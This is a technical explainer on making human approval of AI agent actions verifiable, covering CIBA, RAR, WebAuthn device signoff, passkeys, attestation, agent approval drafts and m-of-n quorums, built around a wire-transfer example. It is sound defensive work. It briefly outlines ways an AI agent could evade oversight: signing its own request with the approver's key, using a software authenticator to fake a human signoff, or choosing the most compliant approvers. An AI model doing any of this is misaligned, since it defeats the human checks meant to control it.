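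For payment credentials and other secrets, MCP requires the server to send the user to a web page whose contents the client and the model can't read. "Accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server must check separately what happened there. It must also check that the person who opened the page is the one the request was meant for. Otherwise an attacker could start a request and get another user to complete it by sending them the link. With that check, the server has its own record of a click by a logged-in user, which a malicious client can't fake. This provides about as much assurance as an approval button in a well-run workflow tool.

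### Asking on another channel

If the agent and the approval prompt share a computer, one piece of malicious software may control both. Sending the prompt to Chen's phone forces an attacker to compromise a second device or deceive Chen.

The simplest form of software approval is a one-time code. To approve a payment, for example, the approver types in six digits that the service sent to their phone. A correct code shows that someone had access to it, but that could be the approver, a caller who persuaded the approver to read it out, or the service that generated it. Unless the message also describes the payment, the approver may not know what the code is for.

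Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a more complete method, which Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define for services that use OpenID Connect, a common login standard. In the wire example it would work like this:

1. The treasury system asks the company's login provider to contact Chen, whom it identifies by an email address or account number. It can suggest that the request expire after 900 seconds.
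2. The provider immediately returns a reference number and sends a prompt to Chen's phone.
3. Chen logs in on the phone and agrees.
4. The treasury system collects the result. It consists of an ID token, which is the provider's statement of who logged in, and an access token, which it can present to the payment service as permission.

The request may include a short "binding message", such as a random code, that appears on both the phone and the device where the transaction began. A customer at a shop till can compare the two codes to check that the prompt belongs to their purchase. If an AI agent runs on a server, Chen may have no second screen to compare with the phone. ConnectID (2026), whose rules cover requests for identity details, requires the message and uses it to state the purpose of the request, which would help Chen more than a random code.

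A clear approval message does not by itself limit what the access token permits. Chen could approve "wire to supplier, $2,400,000" and receive a token that permits any payment. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RAR), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, addresses this by including the transaction in the request as structured data. Its example lists the amount (€123.50), currency, payee ("Merchant A") and account number. RAR also works inside CIBA requests. The provider must reject a request with missing or unknown fields, must show the user what the request asks for, and attaches the details the user granted to the access token. The payment service can then refuse a wire that differs from those details.

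RAR is more error-prone here than an action hash. Hashes can be checked for an exact match, but Lodderstedt and colleagues offer no general way to compare two sets of details, because each service defines its own fields. A payment service that checked the amount but not the account would let an approved sum go to the wrong place. Services also lack a standard way to publish the fields they need, though *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one. RAR is more established than Schrock's drafts, since the IETF has approved it as a proposed standard.

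CIBA and RAR together give the payment service evidence of a recent login, on a separate device, for one described transaction, but that evidence comes from the login provider. The treasury system may ask for a particular kind of login, but the provider chooses the method and reports it. Even if Chen's phone checks a fingerprint, the payment service receives the provider's report of the check, not a signature from the phone on the wire transfer. If one company runs both the provider and the approval tool, an administrator with access to both could fake the whole exchange.

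### Who holds the key

The value of a digital signature as evidence depends on who can use the key. Schrock's class C covers older systems in which the approval service signs on the approver's behalf. An outsider can confirm that the details haven't changed since the service signed them, but the service could sign a second version with another account number, and that signature would be just as valid. The signature therefore protects the record from everyone except the service, which may be the party under suspicion. Schrock requires a class C label on receipts from these systems and advises against using such keys in new ones.

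In class B, Chen's own software holds the key, for example in a phone app or a laptop's password store. Schrock accepts this where WebAuthn is impractical, such as on an approval terminal with no screen of its own. The signature may use the same mathematics as one in class C and cover the same wire. An intruder on the approval service can no longer produce the signature, but can block or delay requests and may still be able to deceive Chen with a false display or tamper with the directory of approvers. Schrock therefore claims only that the operator can't forge Chen's signature, not that it can't obtain an approval Chen never meant to give.

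Much of the remaining risk is on Chen's computer. If the treasury agent runs on Chen's laptop under Chen's user account, it may be able to use the key to sign its own request. The payment service would receive different names for the initiator and the approver, so the rule against approving one's own action would appear to hold.

Class B also covers keys with quite different levels of protection. Malicious software can copy a key from an ordinary file and use it anywhere. A key in a phone's secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware, is much harder to copy, though a compromised app may still be able to request signatures. The payment service can't determine from the letter B which kind of key was used.

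A copied key also casts doubt on past records. The thief can sign an approval today and date it last month, and Schrock concedes that an auditor can't detect this from the signature and its stated time. The auditor needs independent evidence of when the approval existed, such as a timestamp from an outside service. Without it, Chen could also disown a genuine approval by claiming someone had stolen the key.

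### The wire under software approval

Suppose the company ignored its policy and let Chen release the $2,400,000 wire by clicking a button. The record would not prove any of the five claims in "a human approved" to an outsider. Chen didn't sign anything with a key. Chen may have logged in at nine that morning, so the session doesn't show that anyone was at the keyboard at 17:24:40, let alone that it was Chen. The database holds the request, but not what appeared on the screen or what Chen understood.

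A class B signature would support the claim about the key but do little to show that a person was present. CIBA provides better evidence of presence because it requires a login at the time of the payment, and RAR helps establish what was displayed because the provider has to show the payment details. Both depend on the provider's honesty. A bank or insurer would have good reason to ask for more evidence for a payment this large.

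### When software approval is enough

Software approval is much more useful against mistakes than against insider fraud. If an agent misreads an invoice and proposes to pay $3,000 instead of $300, a click is enough to stop the payment, provided Chen reads the amount. An administrator's ability to forge the click doesn't matter in this case because nobody is attempting fraud.

This makes it a sensible tier for frequent, low-value actions that the company can reverse and whose cost it would bear itself. Schrock wants to reserve signed approvals for rare, high-risk actions and use spending limits and lists of permitted payees for the rest.

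The example policy shows how limits can reduce the damage from a forged software approval. At most $10,000 can leave the account in any seven days without a device signoff. If an intruder forged every software approval and the company checked its statements only once every 30 days, up to $50,000 could leave in five bursts. A new or recently changed beneficiary account also needs a device signoff, so the money could go only to accounts the company already pays. Most of those suppliers would presumably return it. An intruder who is also a supplier could keep the money, but the loss would still be limited to $50,000.

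How reversible an action is depends on how soon somebody notices it. A company can withdraw an agent's new permission in seconds, but withdrawing it at noon doesn't undo what the agent has done with it since nine o'clock. Permission changes therefore usually need a higher tier, even though they look easy to reverse.

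## Signoff on the approver's own device

In the example policy, an agent's payments need a device signoff once the running total passes $10,000. Device signoff uses WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made its third version, *Web Authentication* (2026), a finished standard in August 2026.

Websites usually use WebAuthn for login. The site sends the user's device a random number called a challenge, and the device signs it together with some data about the site. The site checks the signature with the public key it stored when the user registered. An old signature can't be reused for a later login because the next challenge will be different.

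Schrock adapts this to approvals by replacing the random challenge with a hash that covers the proposed action. Jordan Chen's phone needs no new hardware, because it signs the challenge the same way whether it is for a login or a $2,400,000 wire transfer.

### One signoff, step by step

WebAuthn also uses the term "relying party", but for the website that registers the key. In this example, that website is the company's approval site, while the payment service still decides whether to release the money. The signoff works as follows:

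1. The approval service computes the action hash from the details of the wire.
2. It puts the action hash into Chen's authorization context, along with the payment service's address as audience, the expiry time, a random number of at least 128 bits and the other items.
3. It hashes this context. The result, the context hash, becomes the WebAuthn challenge.
4. Chen opens the approval page on the phone and reads the details of the wire. The browser records the challenge and the page's web origin (roughly, its domain) in a short text called the client data.
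5. The phone checks Chen's fingerprint. It then signs the client data together with its own authenticator data, which includes a hash of the site's name, a counter and several flags.
6. The approval service sends the signature and everything it covers to the payment service.

The signature in step 5 is

signature = Sign(Chen's private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

where ‖ means that one piece of data follows directly after the other. Before releasing the money, the payment service makes these checks:

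| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The action hash matches the wire about to go out | A change to the amount or account after approval |
| The context hash equals the challenge | Use of Chen's signature with a different context |
| The origin is the company's approval site | Use of a signature made on another site |
| The flags report a PIN or biometric check | Approval by anyone who can touch the device |
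| The signature fits Chen's enrolled public key | Approval with somebody else's key |
| The audience and time are right, and the approval is unused | Use at another bank, after expiry or a second time |

Suppose an intruder on the approval service changes the amount from 2400000.00 to 2400000.01 after Chen has signed. The new action hash doesn't match the one in Chen's context. If the intruder puts the new action hash into the context, the context hash no longer equals the challenge. If the intruder also changes the challenge, the client data changes and the signature fails. To make a new valid signature, the intruder needs Chen's private key, which is in Chen's phone.

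This protection begins only when the service computes the action hash. If the intruder adds the cent before step 1, all the values match and Chen's signature is valid for $2,400,000.01. Only someone who reads the amount and knows what it should be can catch the change.

The origin also protects against phishing. If a fraudster persuades Chen to visit a convincing copy of the approval site, the browser and phone won't let the copy use the key, because Chen registered the key for the real site. This works even if Chen doesn't notice the wrong address. A one-time code lacks this protection, since Chen could type it into the fake site.

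Chen can also refuse the wire. In Schrock's scheme, the device signs refusals too, and a refusal permanently ends that request.

### A touch, a PIN or a fingerprint

Two of the flags record how the device checked its user. According to NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, "user present" means somebody interacted with the device, for example by tapping a security key in a USB port. "User verified" means the device also authenticated its user with a PIN or biometric. A colleague who finds Chen's security key plugged into a laptop can tap it but doesn't know the PIN.

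Even a tap is useful when an AI agent can send requests to the key. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) points out that hardware can stop an agent from copying a key but can't distinguish the owner's wishes from instructions hidden in something the agent read.

Developers have to set user verification to "required", because WebAuthn's default, "preferred", lets a device without a PIN or biometric sign anyway. Schrock requires user verification for every device signoff and makes the verifier check the user-verification flag in the response.

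NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets minimum standards for these checks. A PIN must have at least four characters, preferably six, and the device must allow no more than 10 consecutive wrong attempts. Ten guesses at a random numeric PIN would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with four digits and 1 in 100,000 with six. Biometric systems may wrongly match at most 1 impostor attempt in 10,000. They may allow up to 50 consecutive failures, or 100 if they can detect fakes such as photographs. At the maximum error rate, 50 attempts would give an impostor about a 0.5% chance of being accepted if each attempt were independent.

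These odds are for a stranger making no special effort. A colleague who has watched Chen enter the PIN doesn't have to guess. The "user verified" flag doesn't show whether the device checked a PIN or a fingerprint, but NIST mentions a WebAuthn extension that can report the method.

A phone may recognise Chen's face while Chen is only reading the screen. Where a face scan wouldn't show intent, NIST requires a separate action, such as tapping a button. NIST also generally requires the check that releases the key to be separate from the one that unlocks the phone, although Chen may use the same PIN for both. Otherwise, anyone who picked up Chen's unlocked phone could approve the wire.

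### Synced and device-bound passkeys

A device-bound passkey stays in the hardware that created it, while a synced passkey can be copied, usually through a cloud account, to the owner's other devices. Syncing is convenient when someone buys a new phone, but a signature made with a synced passkey doesn't show that it came from the approver's original phone.

An attacker who takes over Chen's cloud account might be able to recover the passkey onto another phone. That phone would check the attacker's own fingerprint and correctly report "user verified", because the attacker is its enrolled user. The payment service would receive a valid signature with the right flags. NIST identifies account recovery as a potential weakness of synced keys and recommends notifying users whenever it happens.

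Some passkey providers also let people share keys. An executive going on holiday might share one with an assistant so that payments don't stop. The assistant's approvals would then look like the executive's own.

WebAuthn's "backup eligible" flag shows whether a key can be copied to another device, and its "backup state" flag shows whether it has been. The eligibility flag matters more for a high-risk approval, because an eligible key that exists on only one device could be copied to another later.

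Schrock describes class A keys as device-bound, but the draft specifies only two WebAuthn checks for them, the challenge and user verification. A payment service that wants to exclude synced passkeys should also check the backup eligibility flag. Employers can also use device-management software to keep keys on approved devices.

### NIST's levels and attestation

NIST grades logins by authentication assurance level (AAL), which measures confidence that a person controls the keys or other authenticators linked to an account. The current rules are in SP 800-63B-4, which Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* describes AAL2 as high confidence and AAL3 as very high confidence:

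| | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Two factors, such as a passkey with a PIN check | A cryptographic key plus a PIN, password or biometric |
| Synced passkeys | Allowed, with conditions | Not allowed |
| Phishing resistance | The service must offer it | Required |
| Explicit user response to each request | Recommended | Required |
| Longest time before a new login | 24 hours recommended | 12 hours |

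AAL3 doesn't necessarily require a separate security key. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the new version replaces the requirement for a "hardware-based" authenticator with a requirement for a key that can't be exported. An isolated security chip in a laptop or phone can therefore qualify.

These levels apply to logins, not approvals. If Chen logs in at AAL3 at 09:00, the session may last until 21:00, so the login doesn't show that Chen approved a wire at 17:24:40. A company can still apply the levels' requirements for cryptographic keys to device signoff. For a $12,000 invoice, a synced passkey on a managed phone is probably enough, but a $2,400,000 wire seems to justify AAL3's ban on exportable keys.

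The payment service also needs a reason to trust the flags. W3C allows software on an ordinary computer to act as an authenticator, so a program could hold a key and set the "user present" and "user verified" flags with no person there. An AI agent with such a key could produce what looks like a valid human signoff.

Attestation reduces this risk. When an approver enrols a key, the device can supply a signed statement from its maker about the kind of hardware that holds the key. In the Internet-Draft on a proposed approval token, Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT*, requires the enrolment service to check at least four things:

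- The statement comes from a manufacturer the service trusts.
- It contains the random challenge the service has just issued.
- It describes a key held in hardware.
- The key it describes is the one being enrolled.

Without the last check, an attacker could present a genuine attestation from a real phone while enrolling a different key held in software.

Attestation is easiest when a company buys security keys for its approvers and accepts only those models. Many consumer devices don't provide it. NIST advises against requiring it on public websites, because people might switch to text-message codes, which are easier to phish. Attestation describes only the hardware, so it doesn't show who is using it.

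### Signing the payment instead of the session

Banks had to tie authentication to individual payments before AI agents raised the same concern. Article 5 of the EU regulation that contains the payment exemptions requires this, under the name "dynamic linking". When strong authentication applies to a remote payment, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code is invalid. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees.

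A bank could do this in its own app, but the web had no widely used equivalent. WebAuthn once had two extensions for confirming transactions. According to *PSEA Token Profile* (Yossif, 2026), W3C removed them from the second version, and no replacement came into wide use.

W3C's current attempt is a draft, *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026). The browser displays the amount, the payee and the payment card in a window that the website can't alter. After the user agrees and passes the device's check, the device signs data that includes those details, which the bank can then check against the payment. The challenge in this draft serves only to prevent replay.

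W3C calls it a misuse to put payment information in the challenge, and Schrock does something close to this with the context hash. One objection is that the challenge exists to stop replay. This is a weak objection to Schrock's scheme, because every context contains a new random number and so produces a new challenge. Another objection is that every bank would invent its own format. That worry seems to have been justified, given the competing proposals for agents.

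W3C's most serious objection is that ordinary WebAuthn has no standard way to show the user what a challenge represents. The approval page displays the wire transfer, but the phone's prompt may look the same as a login prompt. With Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser displays the payment, so a malicious script on the approval site can't show Chen one payment and obtain a signature for another. This still depends on an uncompromised browser and operating system.

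The draft also provides for a second key, which the browser creates and keeps on one device, to sign the payment details too. If Chen's passkey syncs to a new phone, the browser there will sign with a key the bank doesn't recognize, and the bank can ask for another check. W3C added the second key out of concern that synced passkeys alone may not meet some regulators' requirements for proof that the payer has a particular device.

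Secure Payment Confirmation would only partly suit Chen's wire. W3C's sample request includes the payee's name and web address but not the beneficiary's account number, which business email compromise usually changes. The format is also only for payments, so an approval to delete a database or change permissions would need a different one. The specification was still a draft in July 2026, and W3C requires two independent browser implementations before it can advance.

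### Three proposals for AI agents

Three proposals from 2026, none of them a standard, apply the same idea to AI agents. *Agent Authenticator* is a research paper from November, and OASNT (July) and PSEA (June) are individual Internet-Drafts.

In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) describes a system that gives an agent its own key for each service and keeps the key in hardware, outside the agent's reach. These keys are meant to replace the passwords and access tokens that agents now find in files on developers' machines. In one 2025 attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 such machines.

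Before the agent starts work, a person signs a mandate that lists the services and actions it may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Each request from the agent then carries two flags. "mb" means the agent is acting within its mandate, and "ha" means a human approved this specific action. In a log, these flags separate an $800 payment that Chen allowed in advance from a wire that Chen approved individually.

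Chen's own passkey backs the "ha" flag by signing a hash of the agent's request, which includes the action, the service and a counter. The payment service has to verify this signature, because software on the agent's side could set the flag without asking anyone. Ganesan's assurance levels, AL0 to AL3, measure how well the agent's key and environment are protected, so a request at AL3 may have had no human approval. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

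Thallapelly's OASNT focuses more on what the approver sees. The device signs a hash of the action and a hash of the text it displays. That text has a fixed format with one line for each detail. The payment service recomputes both hashes and must refuse a token that lacks the display hash. Thallapelly's claim that this lets a verifier check the requirement to show the text seems too strong, because a dishonest app can compute the hash without showing the text. Thallapelly acknowledges that the scheme depends on an honest display.

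An OASNT token also includes the device's assessment of its own software as "clean", "compromised" or "unknown", and only "clean" is acceptable. Thallapelly concedes that compromised software could falsely report "clean". A more practical gap is that none of the token's nine fields records a PIN or biometric check. A company would have to establish in some other way that the signing key requires one.

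To prevent replay, the payment service records each token's single-use number, but only after every other check succeeds. If it recorded the number as soon as a token arrived, an attacker could copy Chen's token, damage the signature and submit the copy first. The service would reject the copy but still mark the number as used, so Chen's genuine approval would fail.

Yossif's PSEA is strictest about user verification, requiring a fresh check for every signature. Some phone keys can be set so that one fingerprint check allows any number of signatures for several minutes, and malicious software could use that time to sign a batch of approvals. Under PSEA, the verifier should also compare the reported check with the device's attestation, if the attestation includes that information.

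PSEA also prohibits decimal numbers in the data it hashes, so Chen's wire could appear as 240,000,000 cents. This avoids differences in how programs write decimals, but Yossif also permits amounts as text, so two systems still need to agree on the form.

| | Agent Authenticator | OASNT | PSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver's device signs | Hash of the agent's request | Hashes of the action and displayed text | Hash of the action |
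| Works with an ordinary passkey | Yes | No | No |
| PIN or biometric check | Flag in the passkey's signature | Not in the token | Fresh check for each signature |
| Covers the displayed text | No | Yes | No |

OASNT and PSEA can't use ordinary passkeys because they need signatures over their own data structures, and a WebAuthn device signs only the fixed structure that WebAuthn defines. This is a considerable disadvantage for a company whose staff already have passkeys. A company starting today would probably do better to use ordinary WebAuthn, as Schrock or Ganesan does, and add PSEA's rule of one check per signature.

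### Security keys from Yubico

Companies are already selling parts of this. IT Brief New Zealand's *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (2026) reported a partnership on 25 March between IBM, the security key maker Yubico and the login provider Auth0. Yubico published an account of it with Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting.

In their design, an IBM agent proposes an action and a policy engine decides whether it needs human approval. If so, Auth0 sends the approver a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" using CIBA, a protocol for prompting a user on a separate device. For the riskiest actions, the approver must tap a YubiKey, Yubico's security key.

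Kaul and Yubico say that the tap proves the approver is physically present, ties the approval to a verified identity, prevents replay or remote manipulation, and provides non-repudiation, meaning that the approver can't later deny having approved. These claims go further than the design they describe. A tap alone shows that somebody touched the key, and they don't mention a PIN. They also don't say whether the YubiKey signs the transfer details or only a login challenge. If it signs only a login challenge, the payment service still has to trust Auth0's report of what the person approved.

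Yubico's newer 5.8 firmware could help with this. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* dates its release to 21 July. According to Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics*, it supports Secure Payment Confirmation and includes a preview of a WebAuthn extension for signing other data. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* describes one touch for each signature. The extension might eventually remove PSEA's technical objection to security keys, but PSEA would also require a PIN or biometric check each time. The extension is still a preview, so it isn't yet a good foundation for a payment system.

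### Lost devices, flawed hardware and legal identity

Device signoff shows that an enrolled user unlocked the device, but it doesn't establish that user's legal identity. A family member whose fingerprint is also enrolled on Chen's phone may be able to unlock it. Schrock leaves legal non-repudiation outside the scheme, a more defensible position than Yubico's claim.

The hardware can also have flaws. In 2024 the security company NinjaLab showed that an attacker with physical access to a YubiKey 5 and specialist equipment could extract its private key from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Yubico removed the flaw in firmware 5.7 but can't fix keys with older firmware. NIST recommends that AAL3 hardware resist such attacks but doesn't require it.

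Losing a phone is far more likely. NIST requires a way to invalidate an authenticator as soon as its owner reports it lost or stolen. The payment service must check whether Chen's key is still valid before it releases the wire. An offline check of the receipt can show that the key was valid when the service issued the request, but not that Chen reported the phone stolen five minutes later.

Chen then needs a replacement, and an easy replacement process can undo the security of the original key. If the help desk enrols a new phone after a short call, an attacker only has to impersonate Chen on that call. The company can avoid many of these calls by enrolling two security keys for each approver at the start and keeping one in a safe. If both are gone, enrolling a new key changes the list of approvers, so under the example policy two other approvers must sign for it.

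## Approval by several people: the m-of-n quorum

Under the example policy, Jordan Chen's $2,400,000 wire needs a quorum of two device signoffs. Organisations used two-person rules long before digital signatures existed. The US Air Force's rules for nuclear missiles are among the strictest, and they require much more than a second signature.

### Two keys, twelve feet apart

The best-known two-person rule is the launch procedure for the Minuteman missile, which entered service in the early 1960s. Two officers sit in an underground launch control centre with a safe that has two locks, and each officer can open only one. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the officers check that a launch order is authentic, take one key each from the safe and turn the keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both at once. At each crew change, the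 outgoing officers took their own locks off the safe and the keys were counted, according to a separate National Park Service account (2020).

A crew's two officers together cast only one launch vote. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, explains that a launch takes votes from two separate crews. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) also require a timer of at least 30 minutes on a single launch vote, to give other centres time to notice the command and cancel it. This suggests that one crew's vote could eventually take effect if nobody objected, so the other crews provide protection partly by voting and partly by being able to cancel.

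If only one centre in a squadron can still monitor and cancel launches, its launch panel may normally hold only the code for cancelling them. This prevents its crew from starting a launch that no other centre could cancel.

The U.S. Air Force's (2020) general nuclear safety rules require each member of a two-person team to know the task and be able to detect a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. When maintenance crews secure a launch site's service lift door with two combination locks, no team member may know both combinations. In the launch centre, one officer on duty may sleep while the other works, but both must be awake if, for example, the launch codes are open or someone else is in the room.

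The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described the rule as ensuring that a lone individual cannot perform a wrong act. The 2020 rules give it a more modest purpose, which is to minimise and detect opportunities for such an act.

Only the president can order a missile launch. The crew confirms that the order is genuine and carries it out, without deciding whether the launch is a good idea, whereas people who approve a payment have to judge whether it should happen. The missile rules are a good model for stopping one person from acting alone, but they provide little evidence on whether two people judge better than one.

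### Maker and checker

Banks call their version maker-checker or the four-eyes principle. One employee, the maker, enters a transaction, and a second, the checker, confirms it before the bank carries it out, so neither can complete it alone.

In this arrangement, the maker counts as one of the two people. If a company replaces the maker with an AI agent and changes nothing else, it still has a maker and a checker on paper, but only one human looks at the payment. Anyone automating an existing payment process should therefore recount the people. In Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft, the initiator never counts as an approver, so a quorum of two means two people besides whoever or whatever proposed the action.

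### The conditions in EP-QUORUM

Suppose the company lists three people who may approve large wires: Chen, who is the controller, the treasurer and the finance director. Any two of them are enough. Before the payment service accepts their approvals as a quorum, it has to confirm all of the following:

1. **Valid signatures.** Each approver has completed a separate device signoff, including the PIN or biometric check.
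2. **The same action.** Every approval contains the same action hash. If Chen signs for $2,400,000.00 and the treasurer signs for $2,400,000.01, neither payment has two approvals.
3. **An admitted role.** Each approver is on the list for this kind of action, in the role under which they signed. The head of marketing may have a perfectly good key and still have no say over wires.
4. **Different people.** No approver identifier appears twice.
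5. **No initiator.** The person or agent that proposed the wire isn't among the approvers.
6. **Different keys.** No key appears twice. This catches one phone enrolled under two names, but not one person enrolled twice with two phones.
7. **The threshold.** There are at least m approvals, here two.
8. **The time window.** No approval is dated more than a set time after the first. The default is 900 seconds, or 15 minutes.
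9. **The order, if the policy sets one.** The approvals follow the order of the list.

The check fails if any condition fails, including the first, so two valid signatures submitted with a damaged one don't make a quorum, even when two would have been enough. The approval service must therefore test each signature as it arrives and leave out any that fail. The payment service then repeats the whole check, because it has no basis for trusting the approval service's result.

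The window limits what an attacker can do with a half-finished quorum. Without it, someone who obtained Chen's signature in June could wait until August for a chance to steal the treasurer's phone. But the dates come from the approvals themselves, and Schrock treats them as claims, so the payment service needs its own clock to enforce the expiry time.

A company can also weaken the rule by setting a policy that turns off the requirement for different people, which is on by default. Chen could then fill two places with a phone and a security key. The same setting controls the quorum's own check for whether an approver initiated the request, although Schrock's rules for single approvals separately forbid approving one's own request. It's hard to see why a company would want this setting off for a large payment.

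The conditions also do not cover refusals. If the treasurer declines the wire and Chen and the finance director then approve it, all nine conditions still hold. Under Schrock's draft, the payment service can treat the treasurer's signed refusal as evidence against the payment, but no condition requires it to stop. For a high-risk action, it seems wiser to let one refusal block the action until somebody has found out the reason, since the treasurer may be the only one who telephoned the supplier.

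### Why the first ordering chain failed

Some organisations want approvals in a fixed order, so that a senior person signs after a junior one has done the detailed work. In Schrock's example, a programme officer signs first, then an authorising official, then an inspector general.

The simplest way to enforce an ordered policy is to compare each approval with the list and require the dates to increase, but whoever writes the dates can fake the order. Ordering also makes the policy less flexible. If it requires two approvals from a list of three people, the first two must give them, and the third can't stand in for either.

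Until September 2026, the draft also offered a stronger version in which each approval after the first contained a hash of the previous approver's context, the data that approver signed. In revision 03, Schrock claimed that this proved each person had signed after the one before, and that nobody could reorder or backdate the approvals.

The claim was wrong because the context exists before anyone signs it. A dishonest approval service could proceed as follows:

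1. It prepares the first approver's context and computes its hash.
2. It puts that hash into the second approver's context, and the second hash into the third.
3. It asks the third approver to sign, then the second, then the first.
4. It presents the three signatures in the official order.

Every signature is valid and every hash matches, even though the inspector general signed before anyone else had looked. The link proves only that someone had filled in the earlier form, not that anyone had signed it.

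In revision 04, each approver after the first signs a hash of the previous person's complete signoff, including the signature:

link = SHA-256(profile name ‖ zero byte ‖ JCS(previous signoff))

The profile name is a fixed label that keeps these hashes separate from hashes made for other purposes, and JCS is the fixed way of writing data that the action hash also uses. Computing the link requires the previous signature, which can't be produced without the previous approver's key, so the second signature must depend on a finished first one.

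Schrock no longer accepts the old links as proof of order, and a company can't upgrade old approvals by relabeling them, so the approvers have to sign again. The payment service's own policy must also require the new chain, since an attacker could otherwise remove the links and present the approvals as an ordinary quorum.

The repair looks sound, but it does not prove that the later approver signed "in knowledge of the earlier approval", which is what an escalation chain is usually meant to ensure. The inspector general's phone signed a hash of the authorising official's signoff, but the inspector general may never have seen that signoff on the screen. Schrock also says that the new construction does not prove what time people signed, and that nobody has yet formally proved it secure.

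### A secret in several pieces

People sometimes use "m-of-n approval" to describe a different technique, secret sharing. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any m of them are enough to reconstruct it, while fewer than m reveal nothing about it.

The method for two pieces uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Let the secret be 7, and choose a random slope, say 3. The line is then

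y = 7 + 3x

The three holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read the secret, 7, at x = 0. A holder with only (1, 10) can't determine the secret, because a line through that point can reach any value at x = 0. For a threshold of three, Shamir uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds use polynomials of higher degree. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single piece reveals nothing about the secret.

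Secret sharing protects a backup key well against theft and loss, but it gives no evidence that several people approved a wire. If the secret is a signing key, the signature looks the same whoever brought the pieces together. One administrator may have held two of them. Or two holders may have supplied their pieces on Monday to restart a server, which still had the whole key in memory when the wire was requested on Tuesday. Schrock also distinguishes secret sharing from approval, and forbids software makers from presenting it as EP-QUORUM approval. The exception is a system in which each holder also reviews and signs the action, where those signatures are the evidence.

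### A panel of AI validators

AI systems can also vote on an action. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that a panel of AI validators examine changes to cloud systems before they take effect. In one example, an agent that needs to free disk space finds a folder called "backups/active", misunderstands "active", and proposes to delete the only usable backups. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so it passes ordinary checks.

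The validators use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each signs its vote, some can veto the change, and riskier changes must pass a stricter test. He and Yu tested the system on 500 scenarios. Of the clearly unsafe changes they held back for testing, a single validator approved 18.5% and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel typically took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds.

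That is a large improvement for little added time, and a company could reasonably use such a panel to reject bad requests before a person sees them. But the reported result excludes ambiguous cases, where a person's judgement would presumably matter most. The panel's members are also programs, so even their unanimous approval doesn't satisfy a policy, contract or law that requires two people, as the EU AI Act does for some biometric matches.

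He and Yu's most useful idea for human quorums is to measure the correlation between validators' failures, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. Two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake, so the second adds little. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, He and Yu assume a high correlation, up to 1, for validators built on the same model. People who had the same training and read the same email could also make the same mistakes.

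### How often a quorum fails

If approvers make their mistakes independently, the benefit of a quorum is easy to calculate. Let each approver wrongly accept a bad request with probability p, and let the system ask all n of them. The bad request gets through if at least m make the mistake:

P(failure) = sum from k = m to n of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With p = 0.05, a 2-of-3 quorum fails if exactly two people are wrong or all three are:

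3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The 5% is only an illustration, since few companies know the true figure. The table also shows how often a quorum is available if each approver is reachable 90% of the time.

| Rule | Bad request gets through | Enough approvers available |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 97.2% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.26% | 99.95% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 99.1% |

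A 2-of-2 rule stops almost all bad requests but leaves the company unable to pay about one time in five. Adding people to the list solves that problem but also makes it more likely that two people will accept a bad request. A 2-of-5 quorum is nearly always available, but it lets through nine times as many bad requests as 2-of-2. A 3-of-5 quorum is available more often than 2-of-2 and lets through fewer bad requests, though it takes a third person's time.

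An ordered 2-of-3 policy gets the worse availability figure, 81%, since it always needs the first two people on the list.

The higher failure rates for 2-of-3 and 2-of-5 come from asking everyone and ignoring the refusals. If the company instead sends each request to two available people from the list and rejects it if either refuses, a bad request gets through 0.25% of the time, however long the list is. A longer list still makes it easier to find two available people. However, one mistaken refusal holds up a legitimate payment until somebody reviews it. The company should choose the two people itself, because an agent allowed to choose could learn who approves most readily.

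These figures change if the approvers share some of their errors. Suppose each still errs 5% of the time, but 30% of those errors have a common cause, such as a misleading invoice that would fool anyone. The common cause fools every approver with probability 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, and independent errors add about 0.035² ≈ 0.001. A 2-of-2 quorum therefore fails with probability of about 0.016, more than six times the rate if all errors were independent. In He and Yu's terms, this is a correlation of roughly 0.29.

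The second approver now catches about 68% of the first one's mistakes instead of 95%. Assuming, as before, $15 per check and one wrongful release in 10,000 payments, the loss at which a second approver pays for itself rises to about $220,000. Requiring three out of three approvals lowers the failure rate only from 0.016 to 0.015, and requiring ten out of ten would leave it at about 0.015. When most of the remaining failures come from errors the approvers share, a company gains more by giving them different information than by adding approvers.

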